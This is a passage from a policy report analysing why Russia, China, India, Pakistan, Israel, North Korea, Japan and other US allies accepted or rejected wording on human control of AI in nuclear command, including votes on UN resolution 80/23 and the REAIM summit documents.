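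Russia is not on the list of states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM document, but the organisers may not have invited it, or it may have declined to attend. In the submission, Russia complains that a group of Western states organises "non-inclusive" summits without most UN members and without major developers of AI weapons, "including the Russian Federation". This suggests that Russia was left out, but it does not say that anyone refused it an invitation. Its missing endorsement is therefore not evidence that it read the nuclear sentence in the Seoul Blueprint and rejected it.

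Russia has rejected the summit process. Vorontsov told the First Committee in October 2025 that the summits were meant to get other countries to formally approve arrangements made "behind closed doors". He also objected to reports by expert bodies that the summits had created, calling their conclusions biased. A government that describes the meetings this way would be unlikely to sign their documents, even if it were invited.

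Russia exaggerates some of its complaint. About half of UN members attended the Seoul summit, though Russia says the "vast majority" do not take part. China and the United States both endorsed the first text, so some of the largest developers did take part. Kenya will host the next summit, which makes the label "Western" increasingly inaccurate.

Russia's objection to the word "responsible" is stronger. Russia asks who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria, and it suspects that the leading countries will write rules that constrain their competitors. The 2022 pledge gives Russia some reason for this suspicion, because endorsing it would have meant accepting a standard that the states that made it were using against Russia. The suspicion explains Russia's vote on L.56 less well, because the draft's sponsors had no nuclear weapons and the three Western nuclear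 powers opposed it too.

### Has Russia accepted similar wording anywhere?

The Arms Control Association's factsheet describes Russia's approach to military AI as generally unilateral and lists no joint Russian statement on human control of nuclear weapons. But in the submission, Russia says that its legislation fully provides for the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the parties to the conventional weapons convention approved by consensus in 2019. Russia can therefore accept general principles about AI in weapons when it has a veto over the text. The January 2022 statement shows the same for nuclear policy, but the five leaders issued it seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

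Since then Russia has tied nuclear agreements to the wider conflict. Belousov told the NPT conference that no disarmament initiative "can be considered separately" from the political and strategic context, which he blamed on the West. He said nuclear powers had to remove the root causes of their disputes before any model for reducing nuclear danger could work. Russia's delegate had made a related argument in October 2025 against both L.56 and a UN expert group on verifying disarmament. He said the group should not work in isolation from negotiations on specific agreements.

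The political context is probably the best explanation for Russia's refusal, since it accounts for why Russia rejects wording it says it already follows, but the explanation is incomplete. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia promises in the same national report to continue several existing measures, including notifications, communication lines and non-targeting, an undertaking not to target other states' territory in peacetime. If those measures can continue despite the present hostility, Russia could also accept a sentence about who decides on nuclear use. It has not explained why the political context rules out that sentence but not the measures.

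### Perimeter as a possible motive

Russia may also object because of Perimeter, a command system that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut their communications. Accounts of Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", generally describe it as semi-automatic, with sensors that look for signs of a nuclear attack and duty officers who remain part of the process. If Russia still relies on such a system, it might dislike wording that raises questions about what the sensors do and when officers may act.

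Perimeter could satisfy launch-decision wording if officers must choose to send the order, although Russia would have to explain how this fits its statement that the president decides. The critical-actions wording would also cover the sensors, because they inform the officers. Resolution 80/23 would cover the whole arrangement without prohibiting it. Russia could keep a semi-automatic system under any of these texts, as long as people had a real part in it.

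A broader military argument for keeping such options open is that AI could strengthen nuclear command and make retaliation inevitable, which would reinforce deterrence. *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, lists this among the effects of AI. A planner who accepted that argument might resist limits on automation in NC3 even if Perimeter did not exist. But the passage is about AI in general and is not evidence of the Russian government's intentions.

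There is very little direct evidence that Perimeter is a motive for Russia's refusal. Russia does not mention the system in its explanation of vote, its submission under resolution 79/239 or its June 2026 paper, and neither the Arms Control Association's factsheet nor *Messages from Moscow* connects it with Russia's position. Secrecy would keep the system out of Russia's statements whether or not it affected the vote. Russia's public objections, above all to the forum and the political context, are enough to explain its refusal without Perimeter.

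## How far does China's support go?

China supports human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It affirmed this with the United States in Lima in November 2024 and repeated it in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. It has not accepted wording that clearly covers the steps before and after that decision. It did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint, and it abstained on resolution 80/23, which Russia voted against.

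China has published few reasons for stopping there. Its statements on related subjects suggest that it readily makes promises about when it would use nuclear weapons but avoids commitments about how its warning and command system works. This explanation fits its choices better than a dislike of particular forums or a plan to bargain with Washington, although the evidence is mostly indirect.

### China's choices since 2023

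| Date | Text | Nuclear wording | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | None | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Critical-actions wording | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Statement with the United States, Lima | Launch-decision wording | Agreed |
| October 2025 | Draft of resolution 80/23, First Committee | Whole-system wording | Abstained |
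| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | "All relevant weapons systems" under human control | China's own text |
| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | None | Did not endorse |
| April 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | Launch-decision wording, repeated from Lima | China's own text |

The first entry should be read with caution. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, excludes China from the states that endorsed the results of the first two REAIM summits. But it describes both results as a "blueprint for action", which is the title of only the Seoul document. China endorsed the earlier text from The Hague, a general call for the responsible use of military AI.

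At its Seoul summit, REAIM added a sentence on nuclear weapons to its document, which China did not sign. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. It mentions no such obstacle for China and gives no Chinese explanation for not signing.

China also stayed out of the A Coruña document, which lacks the nuclear sentence, so that sentence may not be what put China off. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, but that hardly explains China's decision. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, gave a more relevant reason: some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The document encourages states, for example, to share information on their national oversight of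 military AI where national security allows.

According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a reporter for the Chinese newspaper Beijing Daily wrote that Washington feared international rules would slow its deployment of AI and erode its lead. A country trying to catch up would also have reason to avoid rules that could slow its deployment.

### How the Lima statement came about

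The United States had wanted a Chinese commitment for some time. GZERO reports that the White House disclosed before the Seoul summit that China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. In the summer of 2024, Tarun Chhabra, the US National Security Council's director of technology, said autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and wanted every country to agree.

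"Near" could cover the advice a leader receives as well as the decision itself, so China may have refused something broader than what it later accepted. Experts told GZERO that China had already indicated at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so directly and officially about nuclear weapons.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on their sentence two months after Seoul. It covers only the launch decision, a limit that probably came from the Chinese side. The United States had promoted the broader critical-actions wording since 2022 and had just endorsed it again in Seoul, so it had no obvious reason to want less from China. It is not clear why China shifted its position in those two months, or whether it received anything in return.

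The two governments describe the agreement in the same terms. In the White House readout, Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same words appear in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), the English text of China's national report to the NPT conference. Both accounts also mention the need for care in developing military AI. The Chinese report was written after China's own 2024 readout, but Dawn reported in 2024 that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

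China went slightly further than it had in Lima by repeating the sentence to all the parties to the NPT. This was 15 months after Biden left office, so China evidently did not see the commitment as a personal understanding with him.

However, China placed the sentence in a section on transparency and confidence-building, next to its joint statements with Russia on strategic stability. It describes its own nuclear command in a different section, without mentioning AI or human control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a "highly centralized" command that carries out the orders of the Central Military Commission, which is in charge of the armed forces and also orders any increase in the alert level. This implies that people give the orders, but the ministry does not explain who checks the information they act on.

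China also writes that it is improving its early warning, command and control, and capacity for rapid response. The Lima sentence does not cover these parts of the system.

### The vote on resolution 80/23 and the white paper

Reaching Critical Will lists China among the delegations that explained their votes on the draft of resolution 80/23, but a limited search did not find the text of that explanation. The day before the vote, China's delegate spoke only about Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, L.4, according to the United Nations transcript.

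The sponsors of the AI text gave China some reason to support it. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly takes note of the Lima statement, and Australia told the committee that it appreciated this support for existing commitments. However, China abstained, and so avoided either accepting the Lima sentence as a starting point for wider commitments or opposing a text that cited its own statement.

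China published its white paper in November 2025, between the committee's vote and the Assembly's. The government wrote that the paper would set out China's arms control policies and its position on security in newer fields, including AI. In the passage the Arms Control Association quotes, China gives people "the ultimate responsibility" and wants them to control "all relevant weapons systems", so that nothing happens without authorisation.

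The passage appears to go further than the Lima wording because it covers weapons systems as well as the decision to use them. A missile that could launch itself would be hard to reconcile with it. But the passage does not clearly cover the software that informs a leader, since an early-warning network is not a weapon and the word "relevant" leaves China to decide which systems count. A leader who acts on a false alarm still bears ultimate responsibility for the result. The stated purpose of preventing unauthorised actions also applies more to weapons used without orders than to orders based on bad information.

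### Reasons China gives in related debates

Among China's arguments on other nuclear subjects, the one about transparency applies most directly to resolution 80/23. In its statement on Japan's draft, China complained that some countries wanted to turn transparency measures into uniform standards, which it called unrealistic, and said it would vote against two paragraphs on the subject. In its national report, China argues that states have different forces and face different threats, so each should disclose information voluntarily and gradually, and that "inappropriate transparency" could undermine strategic stability.

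Resolution 80/23's request for published policies partly meets China's condition, because reporting to other forums is voluntary. This may help explain why China abstained on the AI text but opposed Japan's. But a published policy would still have to reveal something about how China's command system works.

China could also expect critics to use whatever it published. After the vote, the US delegate accused China of building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely", according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). In an earlier First Committee statement that session, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected what it called misrepresentations of its nuclear policy by a few countries.

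China may also think further promises unnecessary because of its policy of no first use. It has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances, and a state that would use them only in retaliation has fewer situations in which software could push its leaders towards using them. China describes its promise as "the most practical measure of transparency". It has sought a treaty on no first use since 1994 and submitted a working paper on the subject to an NPT meeting in 2024.

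But a promise not to strike first does not protect against a false warning. Leaders who wrongly believed they were under attack could start a nuclear war while thinking they were retaliating. China says it would counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack", which may mean it would wait for a detonation. If so, it would run much less risk from faulty warning software. But if it were prepared to launch on warning, the quality of the warning would matter as much as the promise not to strike first.

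China also argues that the states with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, have a special responsibility to disarm first. It says its own force is "nowhere near" theirs and rejects three-way disarmament talks as unfair. This argument makes sense for warhead reductions but is much weaker for human control, because a state can keep people in charge of its weapons without giving any up, and one mistaken launch from a small arsenal would be a catastrophe. China did not insist on different treatment in Lima, where it accepted the same commitment as the United States.

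China prefers to work through the UN disarmament bodies. In the October 2025 statement, it said that the First Committee, the Conference on Disarmament and the Disarmament Commission "must be strengthened, not weakened". It considers the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, the only proper place to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. This preference could have contributed to its decisions in Seoul and A Coruña, but it cannot explain an abstention in the First Committee, one of the bodies China wants to strengthen.

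### Which explanation fits best?

The forum explanation is also hard to reconcile with China's record as coordinator of the talks among the five nuclear-weapon states from August 2024 to August 2025. China has a veto in that group, and no non-nuclear state takes part. In December 2024, a few weeks after Lima, it convened the group's experts in Dubai to discuss nuclear policy and strategic risks. If China objected only to where other states were discussing human control, this was a good opportunity to propose its own text. But China's national report mentions neither AI nor human control in its account of that year. China might have raised the subject privately, or judged that agreement was impossible while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

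China has helped to extend a two-state nuclear pledge to all five nuclear-weapon states before. In 1994 China and Russia agreed not to target strategic nuclear weapons at each other, and in 1998 China and the United States made a similar declaration. All five nuclear-weapon states adopted a joint version in 2000 and repeated it in 2022. The Lima sentence could follow the same course, since it is equally short and no more intrusive. A five-power statement limited to the launch decision would show that China was willing to affirm the principle with states other than the United States, but not that it would accept broader wording.

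China's response to the nuclear texts fits well with the idea that it wants to keep its options open on AI in warning and decision support. It accepted the wording that does not cover those uses and declined to support the two texts that do. China also has a plausible military motive. In its national report, it complains that Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme, is meant to defeat missiles before they are launched. A government with that fear would value tools that detect an attack sooner or help its forces respond in time.

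This explanation does not cover A Coruña, where China turned down a text that had no nuclear wording. There is also no direct evidence that China plans to use AI in these functions. A broader reluctance to make commitments about military practice would explain both the A Coruña decision and the nuclear votes. The A Coruña text concerns testing, oversight and risk assessment, and resolution 80/23 calls for published policies on nuclear command. The Lima sentence requires none of these. China's support for a no-first-use treaty is consistent with this reluctance, because the treaty would restrict when China could use nuclear weapons but would not require it to explain its command system.

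The draft paragraph on human control at the 2026 NPT conference was broader than the Lima sentence, so China's response might have shown how far its support goes. But published accounts do not name China as an objector. It may have been content with the paragraph or preferred to let Russia object.

The main evidence that China is bargaining is that it gave its clearest commitment to the United States and not to a multilateral forum. It could be saving wider wording until Washington offers something in exchange, such as limits on missile defence or a promise of no first use. China's national report mentions both subjects but does not make human control conditional on either. China has also repeated the Lima sentence without asking for anything, which it would have less reason to do if it saw the sentence as a bargaining chip.

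The text of China's explanation of vote would be the most direct evidence on resolution 80/23. China's response to the words "informing and executing" in a setting it trusts would also be useful evidence. If it accepted them in a five-power statement, the forum explanation would be much stronger. If it refused them there while repeating the Lima sentence, that would suggest it objects to the scope of the wording. If it offered to accept them in return for an American concession, that would support the bargaining explanation.

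Talks with Washington could produce such evidence, but as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no talks on applying human control. China and the United States agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but it is unclear whether these have covered nuclear command.

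## Where do India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea stand?

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Unlike China, they took no part in the argument over human control at the 2026 review conference. Evidence of their positions comes mainly from the United Nations and the REAIM summits.

India and Pakistan both say that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and both abstained on L.56, the draft that became resolution 80/23. India said it abstained because the concepts were unsettled and AI might improve nuclear command. Pakistan shares most of the sponsors' fears about AI and has endorsed broader wording than India has, so its abstention probably had more to do with where and how it wants to negotiate. Israel and North Korea voted against the draft, and there is no record that either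 gave a reason.

### India's statements on human control

India stated its position three times in a year. In its explanation of vote on L.56 on 3 November 2025, India (2025) said that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". In February 2026 Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary, told the Conference on Disarmament that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", according to the Arms Control Association. In October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told the First Committee that India supports "the principle" that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*.

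Misri's wording is the broadest. "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include an order to move warheads or raise the alert level, and "control" is a stricter requirement than a decision "taken" by a person. But Tewari returned to wording about the decision to use the weapons, so Misri may not have meant to widen the commitment. Tewari also called the commitment a principle, which applied it to every nuclear-armed state, whereas India had earlier described only its own practice.

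In these statements, India did not promise human control of the warnings that inform a decision or of the steps that carry it out. News India Times described Tewari's speech as a call for "human-in-the-loop" control, but its quotations from him do not contain that phrase.

Misri went further on military AI in general, saying that human judgement and oversight were essential to reduce risks and comply with the law of war, according to the Indian state news service News On AIR (2026). Resolution 80/23 also uses the word "oversight", so India evidently does not object to the word itself. In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) finds that Misri's statement and the resolution both express the conviction that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

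### Why India abstained on resolution 80/23

India abstained. In its explanation of vote, it acknowledged that AI in NC3 "raises questions" but said the subject was very complex and needed further deliberation, including on concepts that states understand differently. It also said that AI could have positive effects in "enhancing NC3" and that states should not stigmatise a technology as a whole.

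India's complaint about concepts resembles Russia's, but India did not say which concepts it meant or call the draft premature. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with India's abstention on the paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda, because the sponsors had proposed the kind of further deliberation that India asked for.

India may have wanted the discussion held elsewhere. On another draft that session, about an expert group on verifying disarmament, it argued that the group should work by consensus and report to the Conference on Disarmament, whose mandate, membership and rules it praised. But India did not make this argument about L.56, and it voted for the verification draft despite its objections.

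India's point about benefits is more specific than that of France, the United Kingdom and the United States because India named the command system itself. As examples of possible benefits, ORF says more accurate information processing could improve early warning, reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch.

India does not seem to be protecting an existing programme. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep firm control of the weapons and the country's defence AI industry is still young. But it also urges India to modernise its NC3 and avoid "doctrinal rigidity". India's abstention is consistent with keeping that option open, although the resolution would not have ruled it out.

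The worry about stigma explains India's abstention on the paragraph about AI's technical flaws better than it explains India's abstention on the whole resolution, since Switzerland also abstained on that paragraph but still voted for the resolution.

India did much the same on L.46, the draft of the general resolution on military AI. India (2025) voted for the text as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs, because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. Its reservations about L.56 were probably broader, since it did not handle that draft the same way.

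India did not endorse the 2026 REAIM document, which has no nuclear wording. The Arms Control Association does not mention India endorsing the Seoul Blueprint, and India does not discuss REAIM in either of its explanations of vote.

### India's alternative: reducing nuclear danger

India's General Assembly resolution, "Reducing nuclear danger", calls for de-alerting (lowering the readiness of weapons so that nobody can fire them at short notice) and de-targeting (no longer keeping missiles aimed at particular targets). According to The Tribune, the aim is to reduce the risk of unintentional or accidental use.

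India and the sponsors of resolution 80/23 both want to prevent accidental use, but India's approach puts limits on the weapons instead of the command system. If missiles need several hours of preparation, officers have time to discover that an early-warning program has reported an attack that isn't happening, whether the mistake came from AI, older software or a tired operator. De-targeting gives weaker protection because crews could restore the targets in a crisis.

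India has not said that it prefers this resolution to 80/23, but it might for several reasons. A government with a no-first-use policy has less need to fire within minutes, so de-alerting suits it. De-alerting would require the largest changes from states that keep weapons on high alert. India would also not have to publish anything about how its command system works.

But de-alerting does not settle who controls the weapons. A government that fears an attack may put its forces back on alert, and it then depends again on the quality of its warnings and the people who check them. De-alerting is compatible with human control, so India's support for de-alerting is a weak reason to withhold support from wording on human control.

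India's resolution has also met more resistance than L.56, with 50 votes against it in the committee in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will. Nuclear-armed states and their allies evidently object more to a text that asks governments to change the readiness of their forces than to one about human control.

A second Indian resolution, dating from 1992, seeks negotiations on a convention to prohibit the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. Mexico voted for it in 2025, despite thinking parts of the text needed updating, but India did not vote for L.56, of which Mexico was the lead sponsor.

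Tewari also said India was ready to turn its policy of no first use, and its promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, into multilateral legal arrangements. Neither newspaper reports a similar offer on human control. In its 2025 explanation, India criticised moratoria on producing nuclear material as "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable". Statements on human control by India and every other government are also voluntary, reversible and not verifiable.

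### Pakistan's broader endorsements

Pakistan has accepted more of the international wording than India. It endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, including its wording on critical actions, and is on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list for A Coruña.

In a submission under resolution 79/239, Pakistan argues that nuclear deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political decision-making, and that AI could remove or weaken these factors. It notes that some states have committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". Pakistan supports this principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

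That wording is about the decision to launch, although "meaningful" may require more than a person approving a machine's recommendation. Pakistan also supports this as a principle but makes no promise about its own arsenal. India is more direct on this point and says what it will do.

Pakistan wants the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a commitment to human control, and in 2023 it proposed adding military AI to the Conference's agenda. The commitment would forbid states from replacing human judgement in decisions on nuclear use. Pakistan also wants a ban on using AI to manipulate data in NC3 systems or to target those systems, and restraints on AI capabilities that could start a pre-emptive strike.

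The Assembly's demand in resolution 80/23 concerns how each state runs its own command system. Pakistan's additions show that it also fears what an adversary's AI could do to its forces. It writes that AI used in surveillance might give a government false confidence that it could find and destroy another state's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Human control of the attacker's nuclear weapons would not remove that risk, because people could still order such a strike, perhaps with conventional missiles, based on the AI's analysis.

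### Why Pakistan did not vote for the resolution

Reaching Critical Will lists Pakistan among the delegations that explained their votes on L.56. Pakistan most likely spoke on 31 October 2025, the day of the vote, because it did not discuss the draft in its statement the day before and did not explain its vote on 3 November. A limited search found no report of what it said, so the reasons given here are inferred from its votes and other statements.

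Pakistan voted for the paragraph on AI's technical flaws, while India abstained. In its submission, Pakistan also warns of "black box" systems that nobody can explain and of early-warning systems that malfunction or are manipulated. It therefore agreed with much of the sponsors' view of the problem and must have had doubts about something else in the text.

The choice of forum is the most likely source of those doubts. In the submission, Pakistan calls the Conference on Disarmament "uniquely suited" to the nuclear side of military AI because it brings the militarily important states together on an equal footing and decides by consensus. The consensus rule protects what Pakistan calls every state's "vital security interests" and would give Pakistan a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly. Pakistan's abstention on the 2026 agenda paragraph fits this explanation.

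But Pakistan also wants the Assembly to discuss the subject. It writes that no single forum will be enough and suggests that the First Committee hold debates on AI and review regular reports by the Secretary-General. In the committee's 2025 debate, Pakistan repeated that the Assembly had a vital role in developing rules. A preference for Geneva would be a better explanation for reluctance than for a refusal to vote for another year of discussion in New York.

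Pakistan's other explanations that week show a broader discomfort with disarmament texts. In the United Nations transcript of 30 October, its delegate said that debate on nuclear weapons could not be reduced to humanitarian and ethical concerns while ignoring the security of states that rely on the weapons "to deter aggression". He also said that NPT conclusions did not bind Pakistan. He was discussing other drafts, and these objections apply less to L.56 because it accepts that the weapons will exist for some time. But its sponsors justify human control as a step towards disarmament and do not mention the threats that lead a state to keep the weapons.

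The resolution's wider scope and its call for published policies might also have mattered to Pakistan. A government that fears a strike on its nuclear forces has reason to be careful about what it publishes. Pakistan does not raise this point in its submission, so there is weaker evidence for it than for Pakistan's concern about the choice of forum.

### What each would accept

| Question | India | Pakistan |
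|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Says this of its own weapons and, in October 2026, as a general principle | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |
| Human control of critical actions | No recorded endorsement | Endorsed in the Seoul Blueprint |
| Human control of the whole NC3 system | Abstained | Abstained |
| AI in NC3 | Sees possible benefits | Stresses the dangers |
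| Preferred next step | De-alerting and legal agreements on non-use | Negotiation in the Conference on Disarmament, with limits on AI for attacking NC3 |

India and Pakistan could both accept a sentence like the one China and the United States agreed in Lima. Pakistan could probably also accept the critical-actions wording, if it stands by its endorsement of the Blueprint. India has not said it rejects that wording, but its hopes for AI in NC3 give it a reason to avoid the word "informing".

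India and Pakistan differ more over what should accompany a sentence on human control than over the sentence itself. India has offered a legal agreement on no first use, which would disadvantage Pakistan far more than India. Pakistan says its weapons exist to deter aggression, including a conventional attack by a larger neighbour, and a promise never to use them first would weaken that deterrent. Pakistan's proposals would constrain India more, if India has the advantage in surveillance and precision weapons that Pakistan attributes to it.

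### Rivalry and the conventional imbalance

India and Pakistan fought a short conflict in May 2025 that killed around 70 people, according to Arab News' *UN disarmament panel passes Pakistan-led resolutions on arms control, nuclear security* (2025). Pakistan has since used it as its main example of the danger. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, Ahmad (2025) told the First Committee that India had used autonomous loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, and dual-capable missiles, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. He called this the first use of such capabilities by one nuclear-armed state against another. Dawn reports that Pakistan's defence minister made a similar point in the UN Security Council that September.

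Ahmad gives one side's account, and India disputes his description of its operation as "unprovoked". Whoever started the fighting, defenders who detect a dual-capable missile on radar cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, and they may have only minutes to respond. In the 2025 debate, Pakistan's delegate asked how an "AI-driven command system" would react to the detection of a high-speed missile.

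That question is about the information that reaches a leader, which wording on launch decisions does not cover. Pakistan's best example therefore supports the wording on critical actions that it endorsed in Seoul, as well as the narrower principle in its submission.

Pakistan also ties nuclear restraint to the balance of conventional forces. In an earlier First Committee statement, it said peace in South Asia required a balance of conventional and strategic capabilities, with reciprocal restraint on nuclear forces and missiles. It complained in another statement that the region's largest state, meaning India, was seeking hegemony with the help of "generous supplies" of weapons from abroad. In its submission on AI, Pakistan also warns that using autonomous weapons and decision aids in a conventional war could escalate a crisis between nuclear-armed neighbours.

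When Pakistan's annual draft on conventional arms control came up in 2024, India (2024) called the idea of preserving a regional balance in defence capabilities "both unrealistic and unacceptable", arguing that states' security concerns extend beyond narrowly defined regions. India did not name China in that passage, but ORF stresses that India faces two nuclear-armed neighbours and has had recent crises with both. A balance with Pakistan alone could leave India weaker against China.

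This dispute need not prevent agreement on human control. Wording on who decides to use nuclear weapons would not limit either country's missiles or aircraft, so India could accept it without agreeing to a regional balance. The lack of such limits also makes the wording less valuable to Pakistan, which wants protection from Indian conventional strikes as well.

### The prospects for a bilateral declaration

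None of the Indian or Pakistani statements described here proposes a joint declaration on human control of nuclear weapons. Either government may have suggested one elsewhere, since this report does not cover their records outside these forums. Pakistan's nearest offer is a "Strategic Restraint Regime", which Ahmad described as a way to avoid a ruinous arms race and said was still on offer. He did not mention human control as part of it.

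Ahmad accused India of evading talks on nuclear and missile restraint, and said that India and Pakistan last held formal talks on confidence-building measures in 2012. If so, they have no regular meeting at which to agree even a short text. But each has told the UN that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they could say so in a joint statement without settling their other disputes.

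### Israel

Israel opposed L.56 throughout, but Reaching Critical Will does not list it among the delegations that explained their votes on the draft. Israel spoke twice during the committee's work on nuclear texts. On 30 October it discussed the drafts on the Middle East and on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, it spoke on 3 November about nuclear testing and the production of nuclear material. It did not mention AI either time, so the reason for its vote is unknown.

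Israel has a long-standing policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. It could not copy the 2022 pledge or publish a policy on AI in its nuclear command system without admitting that it has them. The Arms Control Association's survey of national statements on human control has no entry for Israel.

Israel's policy of nuclear ambiguity limits what it can promise, but did not oblige it to vote against L.56. Israel could say that any state with nuclear weapons should keep humans in control of them without revealing anything about itself. States without nuclear weapons supported this general principle when they voted for the resolution.

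### North Korea

North Korea is not on Reaching Critical Will's list of explanations either, and the Arms Control Association records no North Korean statement on human control.

North Korea's delegate spoke the day before the vote, but only to reject paragraphs about his country's nuclear weapons in three other drafts. He said that its status as a nuclear-weapon state was now in its constitution and irreversible, and that no resolution in the committee should question its right to the weapons or open that right to discussion. He did not apply this to L.56, which makes no special demand of North Korea. If he had meant to rule out all debate about the weapons, voting against the 2026 agenda paragraph would have been more consistent than abstaining.

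North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces would complicate any promise of human control because it provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. It is unclear whether a machine would launch the weapons or officers would carry out orders given in advance. As with Russia's Perimeter, whether the arrangement satisfies launch-decision wording would depend on how much choice the officers had. North Korea has not publicly connected the law with its vote.

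## Why did Japan and other US allies abstain on the UN resolution?

Thirty-one of the 44 states that abstained in committee on L.56, the draft of resolution 80/23, rely partly on US nuclear weapons for their defence. They are Japan, South Korea and the 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons of their own. Some of them have done more than most governments to promote rules on military AI. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, for example, hosted the three REAIM summits held so far.

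Only Japan explained its abstention, citing the need to balance AI's risks against its opportunities. That concern was probably real, but Australia shared it and voted in favour. The abstentions, at least those of NATO members, are better explained by unwillingness to support a text on nuclear command that the United States, France and the United Kingdom all opposed. This explanation fits Japan less well because it voted against those three countries on one paragraph.

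### Who abstained, and who broke ranks

The other 13 abstainers include three nuclear-armed states (China, India and Pakistan) and several countries that depend on a nuclear-armed partner or want to. Belarus is under Russian nuclear protection. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine have sought NATO membership. A treaty makes the United States responsible for defending the Marshall Islands, and Monaco relies on France.

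The other four abstainers, Bhutan, Fiji, Mongolia and Serbia, fit neither group. Fiji at least had voted with the United States that day on another draft, about nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, which only six states opposed.

Of the states that openly rely on US nuclear protection, only Australia voted in favour. The Philippines and Thailand, the other US treaty allies that voted yes, have both joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so their votes are weaker evidence of how a state under nuclear protection weighs the question.

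In Europe, support came largely from states outside NATO. The UN General Assembly record shows that Andorra, Liechtenstein, Moldova and San Marino, for instance, voted for both paragraphs that the committee considered separately.

### The reasons Japan and Australia gave

Japan explained its vote on 3 November 2025, three days after the committee approved the draft (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, *Japan Explanation of Vote (Cluster 1)*, 2025). It said it had abstained because of AI's risks and opportunities and "the need to strike a balance between them". It also recognised the importance of the subject, praised Mexico, the lead sponsor, for consulting states with different views and revising the text, and offered to continue the dialogue with Mexico.

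Japan did not name a paragraph it objected to, but its votes on individual paragraphs fit its stated view that the text was too negative and that more dialogue was needed. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's flaws, which lists dangers, and voted for the 2026 agenda paragraph, which schedules more discussion.

Australia spoke only for itself, the day before the vote. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, its delegate was "pleased to support" the draft but thought it needed more balance and more about the opportunities AI may offer, for example in reducing nuclear risk. The delegate welcomed the last paragraph of the preamble, on AI's possible uses in disarmament, and objected to none of the others.

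Australia also described the draft as a signal of the need for "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the decision to launch, so it is narrower than the draft's own. Australia may have been summarising loosely or chosen a narrow reading that made the text easier to support. Other allies could have done the same.

The remaining 30 allies that abstained are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that explained their votes on L.56. Allies sometimes explain their votes jointly, as when Spain and Australia each spoke for a group of states on L.17, a draft about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. No group did so on L.56, so the motives of nearly all the allies have to be inferred from how they voted.

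### One complaint and three different votes

Several governments complained that the draft neglected AI's benefits, but they did not vote the same way:

| State | Complained about balance or missing benefits | Paragraph on AI's flaws | Paragraph on the 2026 agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | For | For | For |
| Switzerland | Yes | Abstained | For | For |
| Japan | Yes | Abstained | For | Abstained |
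| France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Yes | Against | Against | Against |
| Belgium and Canada | Gave no explanation | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| South Korea | Gave no explanation | Against | Abstained | Abstained |

Switzerland has no nuclear protector, yet it had more objections than Japan. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 November, its delegate said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. The delegate also said the text did not address what is specific about human control in the nuclear field, or set out the follow-up work in enough detail.

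Switzerland also objected to the paragraph about AI's flaws because its references to malfunction, exploitation and intrusion seemed to mix general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI. It thought the wording might also exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Switzerland therefore abstained on that paragraph, but it voted for the resolution because it considered the underlying concerns "legitimate and important".

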